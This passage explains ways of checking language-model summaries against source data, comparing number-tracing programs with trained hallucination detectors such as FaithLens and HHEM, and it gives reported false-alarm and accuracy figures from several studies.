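The checking program must match each number to its own shop and unit. A simpler program that accepted any number found anywhere in the data would accept Station's 90. Allowing calculations on any entries would let through more wrong numbers. For the six shops, the listed figures, the differences between any two shops or any two quarters, and the averages cover 21 of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. An invented spend of 15 dollars would be accepted because Mill had 15 thousand more visitors than Bridge.

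Searching a table for a number's value becomes a less reliable way to find its source as the table grows. When Torroba Hennigen and colleagues searched basketball data for the value of each number in a report, the search picked the right field only 35% to 46% of the time, because many fields contained the same value.

A strict program makes the opposite mistake and flags correct statements, such as "Harbour had twice as many visitors as Bridge" when ratios are not on the list of permitted calculations. In the study of financial summaries, the checking program flagged 35% of the untrained Mistral model's summaries of real company filings that contained figures. Li and Liu attribute these flags to differences in format, since the model had copied the amounts correctly.

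The program could also look for trend words, such as "grew" or "fell", and compare them with the data. It would need to do both, because in one group of texts a rule that only looked for such words flagged 41% of the untrained Mistral model's summaries, mostly for repeating descriptions such as "remained stable" from the source.

### Trained detectors

Trained detectors such as Vectara's HHEM can assess sentences that contain no name or number, which tracing cannot do. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an 8-billion-parameter detector that also explains each verdict.

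In one study, researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge labelled examples and explain its verdicts. They discarded the examples it got wrong, along with explanations that did not raise the probability that the model being trained gave to the correct label. They trained the model on the remaining examples. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts, as well as explanations that led a Llama 3.1 8B without this training to the correct verdict.

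FaithLens outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3 on average over 12 test sets, at a much lower cost. Detecting unsupported claims evidently does not require a large model. But a detector's results on one kind of text may not hold for another. For example, o3 scored 92 on one of the test sets and 68 on a set of news summaries.

Smaller detectors can produce many false alarms. Lakara and colleagues trained one on the internal signals of Qwen2.5 0.5B, including the model's attention to the source. On other models' summaries, the detector flagged 75% of those with hallucinations, but only 31% of the summaries it flagged contained any.

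False alarms also make up a larger share of the flags as the summaries improve. When Lakara and colleagues had their trained models check their own summaries, 93% of the 0.5B model's flags were correct, compared with 48% of the 3B model's. This is partly because the 3B model had fewer hallucinations to find. Of the 100 summaries each model wrote, 76 of the 0.5B model's counted as hallucinated, compared with 31 of the 3B model's.

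For a report on the six shops, tracing is the better check on names and figures because it compares them directly with the list and gives the same result every time. A detector is more useful for sentences that tracing cannot assess, such as "Harbour is popular with tourists". It might also catch "Visits grew steadily", but only if it compared the four totals correctly, and a few lines of code can do that without a language model.
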